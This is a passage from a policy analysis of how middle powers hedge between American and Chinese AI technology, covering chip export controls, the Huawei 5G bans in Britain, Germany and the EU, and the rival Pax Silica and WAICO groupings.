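The January policy also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China. An exporter could get a licence to send an H200 to Alibaba in Shanghai but should expect a refusal if it applied to send the same chip to Alibaba in Johor. This difference may be justified, since American officials can attach conditions to a direct sale and learn who the buyer is. But it is hard to explain to a Malaysian minister who is turning away Chinese customers at Washington's request.

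The conduct of hedging states still matters, even though the objection is right that they are not the only large leak and may not be the largest. Washington can stop its own licensed sales whenever it chooses, but it can stop diversion only with the help of the countries that the chips pass through. If the smuggling estimates are even roughly correct, compliance in those countries has been poor. How much buyers have agreed to also varies enormously, from G42's possible sale to American owners to a Malaysian permit that does not cover rentals.

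### Could access to chips carry safety terms?

The conditions on chip sales so far concern security, meaning keeping chips and computing power away from China. Neither the July rule for the UAE nor the January policy for China sets safety conditions on how the buyer uses the chips, such as requiring it to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The January policy requires an independent laboratory to test whether the chip is as powerful as the exporter claims, but not what models running on it can do.

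Some of the security terms would still be useful for safety. A data centre that is hard to break into protects the weights of dangerous models from thieves of any nationality. The January policy requires exporters to list remote users headquartered in China and several other countries, and requires buyers to screen their customers. A regulator could similarly ask for reports of very large training runs, and the monitoring G42 has built might already record the information needed for them.

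Location checks are technically feasible too. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. Such checks would help against smuggling, and parties to a safety agreement could use them to find undeclared clusters of chips. The checks would not show who is renting a chip or what the renter is training. Neither the UAE rule nor the January policy requires them.

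Hedging states might find safety terms easier to accept than the security terms they already face. A duty to report large training runs applies to every customer, so a Malaysian data centre could comply without turning Chinese companies away. But Washington would set the terms as a condition for American chips, and Beijing might reasonably ask who reads the reports. Malaysia could avoid this problem by writing the duty into the data-centre law it is considering.

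The opportunity is more immediate in the UAE. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by April 2027, they must apply for a new approval, and the Commerce Department will judge the application by American national security and foreign policy interests. Those criteria are broad enough to include testing and reporting on frontier models. But the July rule approved Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and four other American companies in the UAE without any such condition, and G42 could fairly object to a requirement they did not face.

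## What did the choice of 5G suppliers show about pressure to pick a side?

Pressure to pick a side over 5G mobile networks worked slowly and unevenly. For years before it restricted AI chips, the United States asked other governments to give up Chinese network equipment, and many delayed or only partly complied. Britain went from limiting the Chinese supplier Huawei to banning it within six months, but only after an American rule cut Huawei off from the chips it used. Germany faced the same rule but took until 2024 to agree to remove some of its Chinese equipment.

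A mobile network has a core, which identifies users and routes their traffic, and a radio access network of antennas and base stations, which connects phones to the core. Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE supply both. American intelligence agencies feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to gather intelligence and steal trade secrets, according to the Center for American Progress' *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge*. Governments also feared sabotage, because a supplier that maintains and updates a network might be able to shut parts of it down in a crisis. From 2018 Washington asked its allies to keep Huawei out of the whole network, including the antennas, and warned that it might share less intelligence with those that refused. The United States had no large maker of radio equipment, and the main alternatives were Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung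 of South Korea, so a country could comply without depending on an American supplier.

### Britain's inspection centre

Britain had tried to make Huawei's equipment safe by inspecting it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff answered to the British government on security. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 employees at the end of 2020, and all permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they got it, which typically took six months.

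The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered for national security. HCSEC then examined them, including their source code. In 2020 it produced 30 reports: 24 on single products, five on combinations of products as British operators had installed them, and one on software quality. The head of the NCSC chaired HCSEC's oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

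In its *1st Annual Report*, the board concluded that HCSEC had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". By the *2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this. The *2018 Annual Report* also raised doubts about whether Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

One reason was that the inspectors could not be sure they were reading the right code. A computer turns source code into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. If inspectors build the binary themselves and it matches the one in the network, they know they examined the source code in use. Huawei's build process was so untidy that HCSEC often couldn't get a match. Huawei also relied on an old operating system from another company that would soon stop fixing its flaws. The code itself was also poor. In one base-station product,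 the inspectors found 70 complete copies of four versions of the same encryption library, so a programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily have missed the others.

Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post in 2019 that the board did not blame the Chinese state for these defects. That was only partly reassuring, because careless code gives any attacker more ways in, and an inspector may mistake a deliberate flaw for an accidental one.

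The board lowered its assurance because the inspections were working. Its 2017 report attributes the concerns to "the proper functioning" of the oversight arrangements. More inspection gave the government better reasons to distrust Huawei's engineering, but inspection could not establish how Beijing might use the company later. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reported that in 2020 the board found little progress on the faults it had identified a year earlier, although it still considered the risks manageable. In its 2021 report, the board found considerable progress on particular faults, including the matching of binaries, but no overall improvement in quality.

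Still, for ten years the centre let Britain use a supplier it distrusted, with a better idea of the risks than most of Huawei's other customers had.

### From a cap to a ban

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei keep a limited role in the country's 5G networks. It barred operators from using Huawei equipment in the network core or near sensitive military and nuclear sites, and capped the company's share of the radio access network at 35 percent. Britain is a close American ally rather than a hedging state, but this decision looked much like a hedge. Operators kept a third supplier besides Ericsson and Nokia, and ministers hoped to keep both Chinese goodwill and access to American intelligence.

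Washington objected strongly, and so did many of the government's own MPs. In March, 38 Conservatives voted for an amendment to remove Huawei altogether, but the government defeated it by only 24 votes and kept its policy.

On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Huawei depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its best chips, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* lists the rule change among several American measures that year, including $1.9 billion from Congress to remove Huawei equipment from American networks.

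The NCSC reviewed its advice and concluded that Huawei would have to replace its usual chips with unfamiliar ones and redesign its products around them. Ten years of inspections would then be little help in judging the equipment Britain was going to buy, and the NCSC no longer expected to be able to manage the risk. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that these measures and the January decision together would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

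The chip rule is the best explanation for the timing. The government knew in January about Huawei's bad software and its ties to the Chinese state, and the oversight board published no new report between the two decisions. American officials had already made their threats about intelligence. The new element in the technical advice was Huawei's supply chain. The long deadline also fits this explanation, because the American rule did not affect equipment that Huawei had already delivered.

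However, the chip rule may have mattered partly because it gave ministers a respectable reason for what they now wanted to do anyway. They risked defeat by their own MPs in a later vote. China's handling of the pandemic had hurt its reputation in Britain, and at the end of June it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, a former British colony. British officials reportedly told Huawei in private that American political pressure had also played a part. Without the chip rule, the government might have tightened the cap or imposed a ban a year later, but it seems unlikely that it would have reversed its own technical advice in July.

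### Germany's long delay

Germany faced similar pressure from both sides and avoided a clear answer for much longer. In March 2019, the American ambassador warned the German government in a letter that using Huawei could reduce intelligence sharing. In December, the Chinese ambassador said there would be consequences if Germany excluded the company, and mentioned how many German cars China bought. A 2021 law let the interior ministry ban particular components but did not name Huawei.

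*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* compares Germany with Japan and Britain. All three wanted to keep both their trade with China and their security ties with the United States. Each government avoided an explicit, final or single decision, but still made Huawei less likely to take part in its 5G networks. This description fits Britain least well, because its July 2020 ban was explicit.

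In July 2024 Germany's interior ministry finally reached an agreement with the three big operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. They would remove Huawei and ZTE from the 5G core by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they would also replace critical functions in the two suppliers' software that manages the rest of the network. The agreement largely left out the antennas and base stations, which make up most of a mobile network.

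In November 2026 Germany was considering whether to close that gap. The Federal Network Agency planned to class every function of a 5G base station as critical, according to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), and the interior ministry could then forbid Chinese suppliers. The agency argued that base stations perform central control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. That argument undermines the idea behind both the 2024 agreement and Britain's cap, that a risky supplier is tolerable at the edge of a network if it stays out of the core.

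All the operators call the plan disproportionate, and the agency has set no date for a final version. Semlali (2026) explains in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* that replacing the equipment would be awkward because Huawei and ZTE sell integrated systems whose parts don't always work with those of other makers. Operators were able to install more of the equipment with every year of delay.

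### Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia ended up with suppliers from both sides. It first planned a single state-run 5G network and in 2021 hired Ericsson to build it. Two years later Anwar Ibrahim's government decided to allow a second network, although American and European envoys reportedly warned that a role for Huawei could harm security and foreign investment. In November 2024 the regulator chose the operator U Mobile to build the second network, and U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE as its suppliers.

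Two networks cost more to build than one, but they give Malaysia some insurance, because one would still work if either group of suppliers stopped selling to the country. The government might have allowed a second network even without any rivalry between Washington and Beijing, though. Malaysian operators had complained about the state network's monopoly, and the government presented the second network as a way to create competition.

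The UAE refused to give up Huawei even for advanced American weapons. Its national operators built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment. In January 2021 it agreed to buy 50 American F-35 fighter jets, and Washington then pressed it to remove Huawei, fearing that the networks could help China learn about the aircraft. In December the UAE suspended talks on the jets, citing costs and restrictions on its sovereignty. It kept Huawei and continued to buy other American technology.

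G42 did give up its Huawei equipment, but one company's servers are much easier to replace than a country's mobile network. G42 also had no good substitute for American AI chips, whereas the UAE could and did buy fighter jets from France.

| Country | Decision | How long Chinese equipment can stay in 5G networks |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ban on new purchases after 2020, then removal | Until the end of 2027 |
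| Germany | Phased removal by agreement with operators | In the core until the end of 2026, in critical management functions until the end of 2029, in base stations undecided |
| Malaysia | One network from Ericsson, another from Huawei and ZTE | No limit |
| UAE | Huawei stays in national networks | No limit |

### What the EU's voluntary rules achieved

The EU tried to get its members to act together without forcing them. In January 2020 they agreed on the 5G toolbox, which recommends that governments assess how risky each supplier is, keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network and avoid depending on a single company. It does not name Huawei or China. In 2023 the European Commission went further and called restrictions on Huawei and ZTE "justified and compliant with the 5G Toolbox".

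EU governments were much quicker to adopt powers to restrict high-risk 5G suppliers than to use them. By the 2023 progress review, 21 of the 27 member states had laws granting these powers and three more were preparing them, according to the 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*. Only ten had imposed restrictions, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The number was still ten in February 2024, when Euronews (2024) named Sweden and Latvia among them. It had risen to 11 by August, according to Kroet (2024) in *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE*, and to 13 by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*.

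| Date | EU members that had restricted high-risk suppliers |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 10 of 27 |
| February 2024 | 10 of 27 |
| August 2024 | 11 of 27 |
| January 2026 | 13 of 27 |

Six years of voluntary coordination got just under half of EU members to act. Every government had endorsed the toolbox, but the commitment was shallow, because a government can pass a law that lets a minister ban a supplier without giving anything up until the minister uses it. Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) found that by March 2026 the only EU members without any such framework were Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary, while Croatia's was still a proposal.

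The count is a rough measure. It gives Latvia the same weight as Germany, whose market matters far more to Huawei. It also misses companies that acted before their country had a law on the subject, such as Orange and Proximus in Belgium, which chose Nokia in 2020. The toolbox may have encouraged such choices by warning operators that a ban could come later.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding law, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. Under the draft, the EU could designate a country as a cybersecurity risk and treat suppliers with ties to it as high-risk. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove those suppliers' parts from key network assets, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act*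 (2026).

Member governments have since weakened both provisions. They want a more flexible deadline that accounts for the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting that they dropped the designation of countries at the end of November because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Earlier that month, China's commerce ministry had urged European countries with bans to "correct their erroneous practices", in the words of Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026).

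The EU could still ban individual companies, so the change may not help Huawei much. The Dutch and Japanese governments similarly wrote export controls that did not name China. But European regulators would have to make a separate case against each company, and a new Chinese supplier could sell its equipment until they did. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence. The Parliament and EU governments still have to agree on a final text.

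Germany and Spain are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026). In October 2026, Germany was moving towards excluding Huawei, while Spain had decided to keep the company in its mobile networks.

### Which states restricted Huawei

Statistical comparisons suggest that ties to the United States mattered a good deal. Political scientists rated states on a four-point scale, from fully accepting Huawei to fully rejecting it, and tested several explanations with ordered logit, a regression method for ranked outcomes. States that relied on the United States for their security tended to reject Huawei. The states weakest relative to China tended to accept it, so fear of China seems to have led weak states to accommodate Beijing more often than to resist it.

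In a quantitative MA thesis, Weijia Li found that great-power influence through arms transfers was pivotal in countries' decisions on trade and technology. Li also questions the theory of commercial peace, which holds that trade makes states more accommodating towards each other, and points to protectionism as an influence on policy. If Li is right, a country's trade with China is a poor guide to how its government will treat a Chinese supplier.

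These tendencies have large exceptions. The UAE buys many American weapons but kept Huawei. Hungary belongs to NATO but had no framework for restricting suppliers in 2026. Germany relies on American protection more than most countries do, but it hesitated for five years.

Regime type is especially hard to separate from alliances, because most of the states that rejected Huawei early were both democracies and American allies. They were also rich enough to afford Ericsson or Nokia, and several, such as Australia, acted before their operators had built 5G networks. A correlation between rejecting Huawei and any one of these features could be due to another.

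The statistics are also weakest on hedging states. Countries that have banned or welcomed Huawei are fairly easy to classify. It is much harder to classify a country that has passed a law without using it, or has let operators quietly drop Huawei, as hedgers tend to do. Moving Germany one step on the scale could change a reader's view of whether allies resisted American pressure.

### Does inspection create trust?

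For AI, the lesson of Britain's Huawei ban is that a test result is only good for the version that the testers examined, and only while they can expect to examine the next one. HCSEC had cleared staff, access to source code and ten years of practice, and its inspections supported a limited role for Huawei until the product was about to change. The British government then banned Huawei. The more obvious lesson, that testing a distrusted supplier's product doesn't make people trust the supplier, is less accurate because it doesn't account for that earlier limited role.

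This problem is worse for AI models that run on a developer's own servers. HCSEC could at least compare binaries, but a developer can change such a model overnight, and a foreign government that tested it last month may never find out.

Open models avoid that problem. A government that downloads the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and check that every ministry is running the same file its testers examined. The opacity that Tran describes is a harder problem. HCSEC's engineers could point to an outdated library and explain why it was dangerous. Someone testing a model for hidden behaviour mostly has to try many inputs, and this does not show how the model would respond to an input nobody tried.

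The centre's ownership also matters for anyone who wants to copy it. In 2020 a contractual matter limited, in practice, which products the NCSC could get analysed. The oversight board traced the problem to uncertainty about new telecoms legislation and insisted that no contract or negotiation should constrain the NCSC's choice. An AI developer that pays for its own inspectors could similarly limit what they examine without breaking any promise.

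### Did supply move states more than persuasion?

Britain changed its decision on Huawei after sanctions disrupted the company's supply, though two years of persuasion had failed to change it. The disruption also affected Huawei's customers elsewhere. MITRE (2022), an American non-profit research organisation, found that sanctions had reduced trust in Huawei's ability to deliver in future, and that its shipments fell in several markets as competitors took its share.

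The chip rule applied to Huawei everywhere, but neither Germany nor Spain followed Britain in banning the company. If supply alone had decided the matter, all three would probably have acted at about the same time. Unlike the other two, Britain had an inspection system that relied on detailed knowledge of Huawei's products, a parliamentary revolt and a particularly close intelligence relationship with the United States. A change in supply seems to prompt quick action only from governments that already have reasons to act.

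Such pressure may also wear off. *Backfire* (2025), by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues that the controls accelerated Huawei's innovation and hurt American firms because Washington had underestimated Huawei and its support from the Chinese government. The two findings are compatible, since a supplier can lose customers for a few years and come back less dependent on American technology. The controls were also only partial. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump and Biden administrations together allowed more than $60 billion of transactions between American firms and Huawei.

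The lesson from 5G applies best to AI hardware, because a data centre that wants to expand is affected at once if Nvidia stops delivering chips. Nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. American chip controls could slow the development of the next Chinese open model, but the current one would keep working in Riyadh or Jakarta for as long as someone ran the servers.

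### The cost of leaving

Operators have a strong reason to resist a ban on equipment they have already installed. Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reported that seventeen chief executives of European operators warned in September 2026 that the EU's plans could cost the industry up to €40 billion. In Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026), the operator Drei put its own cost at several hundred million euros, for several thousand sites over several years. The companies would have to pay and Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, so both had reason to stress the expense. Even half the estimated cost would be large enough to explain why governments prefer long deadlines.

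Britain's experience suggests that the cost of replacing equipment affects when a state drops a supplier more than whether it does. Britain had plenty of Huawei equipment and banned it anyway, but gave operators seven years to remove it. A bloc leader that demands immediate removal from a state with a lot of Chinese equipment in its networks is therefore likely to get a refusal, or a promise that the state later breaks. Paying for the replacement would help, as Congress did for American operators. Washington could have offered something similar to governments it wanted to persuade.

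The comparison with 5G is weakest for open-weight AI models. An engineer can download a replacement in a few hours and run it on the same servers. The user still has to adapt the new model to local languages, repeat the safety tests and fix any software that depended on how the old model behaved. For a large ministry that could take months, but it would cost far less than rebuilding a radio network. A government could also keep an American and a Chinese model ready and switch between them, which would let it hedge at low cost.

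Data centres are more like mobile networks. Their owners spend billions on chips, and engineers write software for a particular maker's chips, so switching from Nvidia to Huawei would mean buying new hardware and rewriting much of the code. A state that wants to keep its options open therefore has to be much more careful about whose chips it buys than about whose models it tries.

States also have fewer alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers in AI than they had in 5G. A country that gave up Huawei could buy from companies in Sweden, Finland or South Korea. The leading AI models come from the United States and China, so a government that drops one side's models will mostly come to depend on the other's. That gives it more reason to hesitate than Germany had over Huawei.

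A ban on Chinese models would also be hard to check. In June 2026 the German government did not have a full overview of which Chinese components were in its critical infrastructure or where they were, according to its answer to a parliamentary question from the Greens (*Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen*, 2026). Those components are physical objects that had to be bought, delivered and installed, whereas a downloaded model may leave no invoice, and a company can rename it or build it into another product.

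## Can a state still join both the American and the Chinese AI groupings?

For now, a state can join both Pax Silica, the American grouping, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Chinese one. Only Kazakhstan is known to have done so, and the United States objects. Washington wants other governments to stay out of WAICO, much as it wants them to give up Huawei's network equipment. Expense slowed Germany in giving up that equipment, but leaving WAICO would cost a government very little money.

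### What the groupings offer and ask

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) describes cooperation on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Nine more parties signed in late June 2026, around a summit in Washington, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Brookings counted 24 signatories in September, although ITIF had counted 25 in August.

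The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding. According to Reuters, its signatories get access to shared investments in AI projects, and Washington hopes to move them towards joint export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some observers therefore see a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, though the State Department has always presented the group as more about AI than chips.

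In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, commits them to little. They "aim to champion" regulation that favours growth, "seek to foster" private investment and will "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. The statement does not require them to stay out of other groupings.

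WAICO is a more formal organisation, with a treaty, a council and a secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the treaty article by article. Members pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, and must give at least a year's notice to leave. The council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. If all 38 signatories ratified the treaty, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision, so on paper the other members could outvote China.

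The organisation plans to train officials and engineers, share technology and match members that need AI products with members that supply them. The offers that accompanied its launch included 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to CISS, Tsinghua University's research centre on international security. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the organisation has 37 members, mostly in Asia and Africa, and most have limited technological abilities. The larger economies among the members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam.

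| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 24 or 25 | 35 | 38 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Joint statement of intentions | Treaty |
| Main benefits | Shared investments | Symbolic alignment with Washington | Training, technology and trade contacts |
| Formal duties | None that bind | None that bind | Dues, and a year's notice to leave |
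| Membership of rival groups | The State Department objects | The text does not forbid it | Open to any state |

WAICO had not started full operations by November. China's legislature ratified the WAICO treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to ratify it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so it needs two more. Magliveras warns that an organisation with only three members would hardly be multilateral, and that its future would be in doubt if the others were slow to follow.

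WAICO's treaty has stronger language on AI safety than the AI Opportunity Statement. One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI risks together and promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI, but its one promise about regulation is to keep regulation friendly to growth. Neither text requires anyone to test a model, report a training run or hold back a dangerous product. The treaty also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

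Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But few of its members have frontier developers, so binding safety rules would apply mainly to Chinese companies. The council seems very unlikely to adopt such rules against the wishes of China, which proposed the organisation and hosts it. Both groupings have attracted many states by requiring little of them.

### Kazakhstan signs twice

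Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement.

Kazakhstan has a lot to gain from each side. Chan and Tang report that a deal its government made earlier in 2026, with Nvidia involved, could bring up to $10 billion for a complex of data centres. Local officials say Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Xi Jinping met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to expand cooperation. In return, Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals and cheap electricity. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the reporters that "everyone is hedging" but that the country was in a "very precarious spot".

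The American objection became public on 14 August, when Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and, without naming China, ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed American official described the message as "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. There is still no public confirmation that the department sent it.

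American officials have been friendly to Kazakhstan since then. In September the US consul general said that relations had "never been stronger" (Kemelova, 2026, *‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*). In November Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, met Kazakhstan's special representative for talks with the United States (Radio Azattyk, *Заместитель госсекретаря США встретилась в Вашингтоне со спецпредставителем Казахстана*). In October, between these two events, the State Department told Chan and Tang that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for superintelligence.

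Neither side has visibly changed course. Kazakhstan was still in both groupings in late October, and Washington has not announced any expulsions.

The draft letter objected to membership, which is easy to establish, while the October statement objects to substantive engagement, which is open to interpretation. Kazakhstan could stay on WAICO's list, send a junior official to meetings and argue that it was not engaging substantively. The new wording could also cover a state that worked closely with WAICO without ever joining. Washington may have chosen it to keep its options open, or the change may just reflect a press officer's phrasing.

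Kazakhstan can also delay by not ratifying the treaty. Until it ratifies, it is a founding signatory but owes no dues and can leave without giving a year's notice. This hedge would commit it to little and would let Washington postpone a decision as well. The first test will probably come when WAICO begins work and Kazakhstan must decide how far to take part.

The threat of expulsion is weaker than it looks because Washington wants Kazakhstan's minerals. Reuters reports that the United States hopes to deny China resources for AI, and expelling a mineral supplier that borders China would work against that aim. Washington could apply more precise pressure through export licences for Nvidia chips. By withholding them, it could delay the data centres without expelling Kazakhstan, which has no other supplier of comparable chips.

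China has even less reason to make an issue of membership. Its government has financed projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research lab AidData, cited by Chan and Tang. WAICO has 38 members including China, so at least 40 of those countries are not members. A government that stayed out of WAICO to please Washington might therefore keep most of the practical benefits of dealing with Beijing. The exclusivity demand would then change who attends which meetings but do little to reduce dependence on Chinese technology.

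### Indonesia, Singapore and the European Union

Indonesia, by contrast, is in WAICO and has only discussed joining Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said in October that the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system. Washington can refuse a new member more easily than it can expel an existing one, so Indonesia may have hurt its chances by signing with China first.

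Singapore is a harder case for the United States. It was one of Pax Silica's first seven signatories, it is getting a new Anthropic office, and it has said it is considering joining WAICO. If it joined, the United States would have to penalise a founding member or accept an exception to the rule. Singapore has also gained little from signing early. The American chip rule of November 2026 put it under the same licence requirement as Malaysia, which belongs to WAICO.

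The European Union (EU) joined Pax Silica only in late June, after France at first opposed it. Brookings treats the disagreement as a sign of European fragmentation. Nobody expects the EU to join WAICO, and Magliveras points out that it already has its own binding AI law. A rule against dual membership therefore does the EU no direct harm.

But the wording of the draft letter could still affect the EU. Brookings notes that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" could cover projects that have nothing to do with China, such as a joint European, Japanese and Korean effort to train models. Washington might consider an ally disloyal for wanting to depend less on American AI, even if the ally moved no closer to Beijing.

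### The June cut-off

Two weeks before the Pax Silica summit, the United States gave its allies a good reason to want such a project. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive to the AI developer Anthropic, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models. Brookings explains that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

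The timing made it worse, because less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The administration also appears to have pressed OpenAI to limit access to its newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies, and Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July.

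The American government's directive made no exception for members of its own grouping, Pax Silica. A British or Japanese hospital that had come to rely on Mythos would have lost access for the three weeks that the cut-off lasted.

Yet the cut-off did not immediately drive states away from Washington. The EU, Kazakhstan and the other June signatories joined Pax Silica while the directive was still in force. They had probably decided to join before 12 June and saw no reason to back out over a restriction that might soon end, though they may have hoped that membership would make another cut-off less likely.

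Governments have mostly responded by trying to build or secure their own AI capacity, though few of these efforts began with the cut-off. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings notes that this is less than the EU had discussed in early 2025. South Korea is supporting competing groups of companies that develop Korean models. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to build models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so American restrictions could still affect it.

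Close US allies have not moved towards the Chinese grouping. No NATO member appears on SESEC's list, nor do Australia, Japan or South Korea. But some may use more Chinese technology. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

The cut-off gave close allies a reason to hedge, because it showed that Washington could withdraw, at very short notice, a model they depended on. Whether they have a good enough alternative depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy's term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. A ministry can keep a downloaded Chinese model in reserve and, if the gap is small, lose little by switching to it. For tasks where the gap is large, as it might be for defending a power grid against a cyberattack, the reserve model may not be good enough.

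Chinese developers are not fully dependable either. Reuters reports that Beijing is weighing limits on overseas access to some of China's leading models. Such limits would leave foreign users with the versions they had already downloaded, which would become outdated.

Winter-Levy suggests that middle powers look for leverage at chokepoints in the supply chain, which would be valuable in almost any future. The Netherlands and South Korea already have some. Brookings warns against using such positions to pressure Washington openly, since this would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. Still, an American official who wants to cut off a country that makes essential parts for American chips has to consider how that country might retaliate. This leverage is insurance against the United States rather than a hedge between the two powers, and it is probably the best insurance a close ally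 can get.

### Less room or more demand?

The cut-off and the exclusivity demand bear on a dispute among scholars of hedging. The political scientist Alexander Korolev argues that sharper rivalry leaves less room for hedging because great powers become less willing to tolerate states in between. Kuik's work suggests that rivalry makes hedging more attractive because it raises the stakes and the uncertainty that states want to insure against.

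*Is it wiser for middle powers ‘not to take sides’* (Yang, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in Beijing in July took a view close to Kuik's. Jia Qingguo of Peking University said that taking sides would limit middle powers' diplomatic space. Jonathan Fried, who chairs a Canadian committee on Pacific economic cooperation, called hedging "an insurance policy". Chinese speakers have an interest in giving this advice, because most states that might otherwise choose a side are closer to Washington. Fried, as a Canadian, has less reason to please Beijing. Earlier in the year, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged middle powers to unite.

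Only one country is on both membership lists, which at first sight supports Korolev. But WAICO is less than five months old, and many of its members may never have had a choice. Iran and Cuba, for example, are not realistic candidates for an American technology partnership. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that the two groupings recruit from different levels of the same supply chain rather than from rival ideological camps. If so, the overlap may be small more because of what each grouping was looking for than because of American pressure.

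WAICO's growth doesn't settle the matter either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that membership rose from 29 to 38 in the first month. At least five of the new members signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That was two weeks before the draft letter became public, so they may not have been defying Washington. Reports in November still gave the number of founding members as 38. The American warning may have put others off, but it is also possible that most interested countries had already signed or that later arrivals do not count as founders.

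Officials' statements fit Kuik's account better. Indonesia said it wanted to be part of both groupings, and Singapore said, after the American position was known, that it was considering the Chinese one. Kazakhstan remains a member of both.

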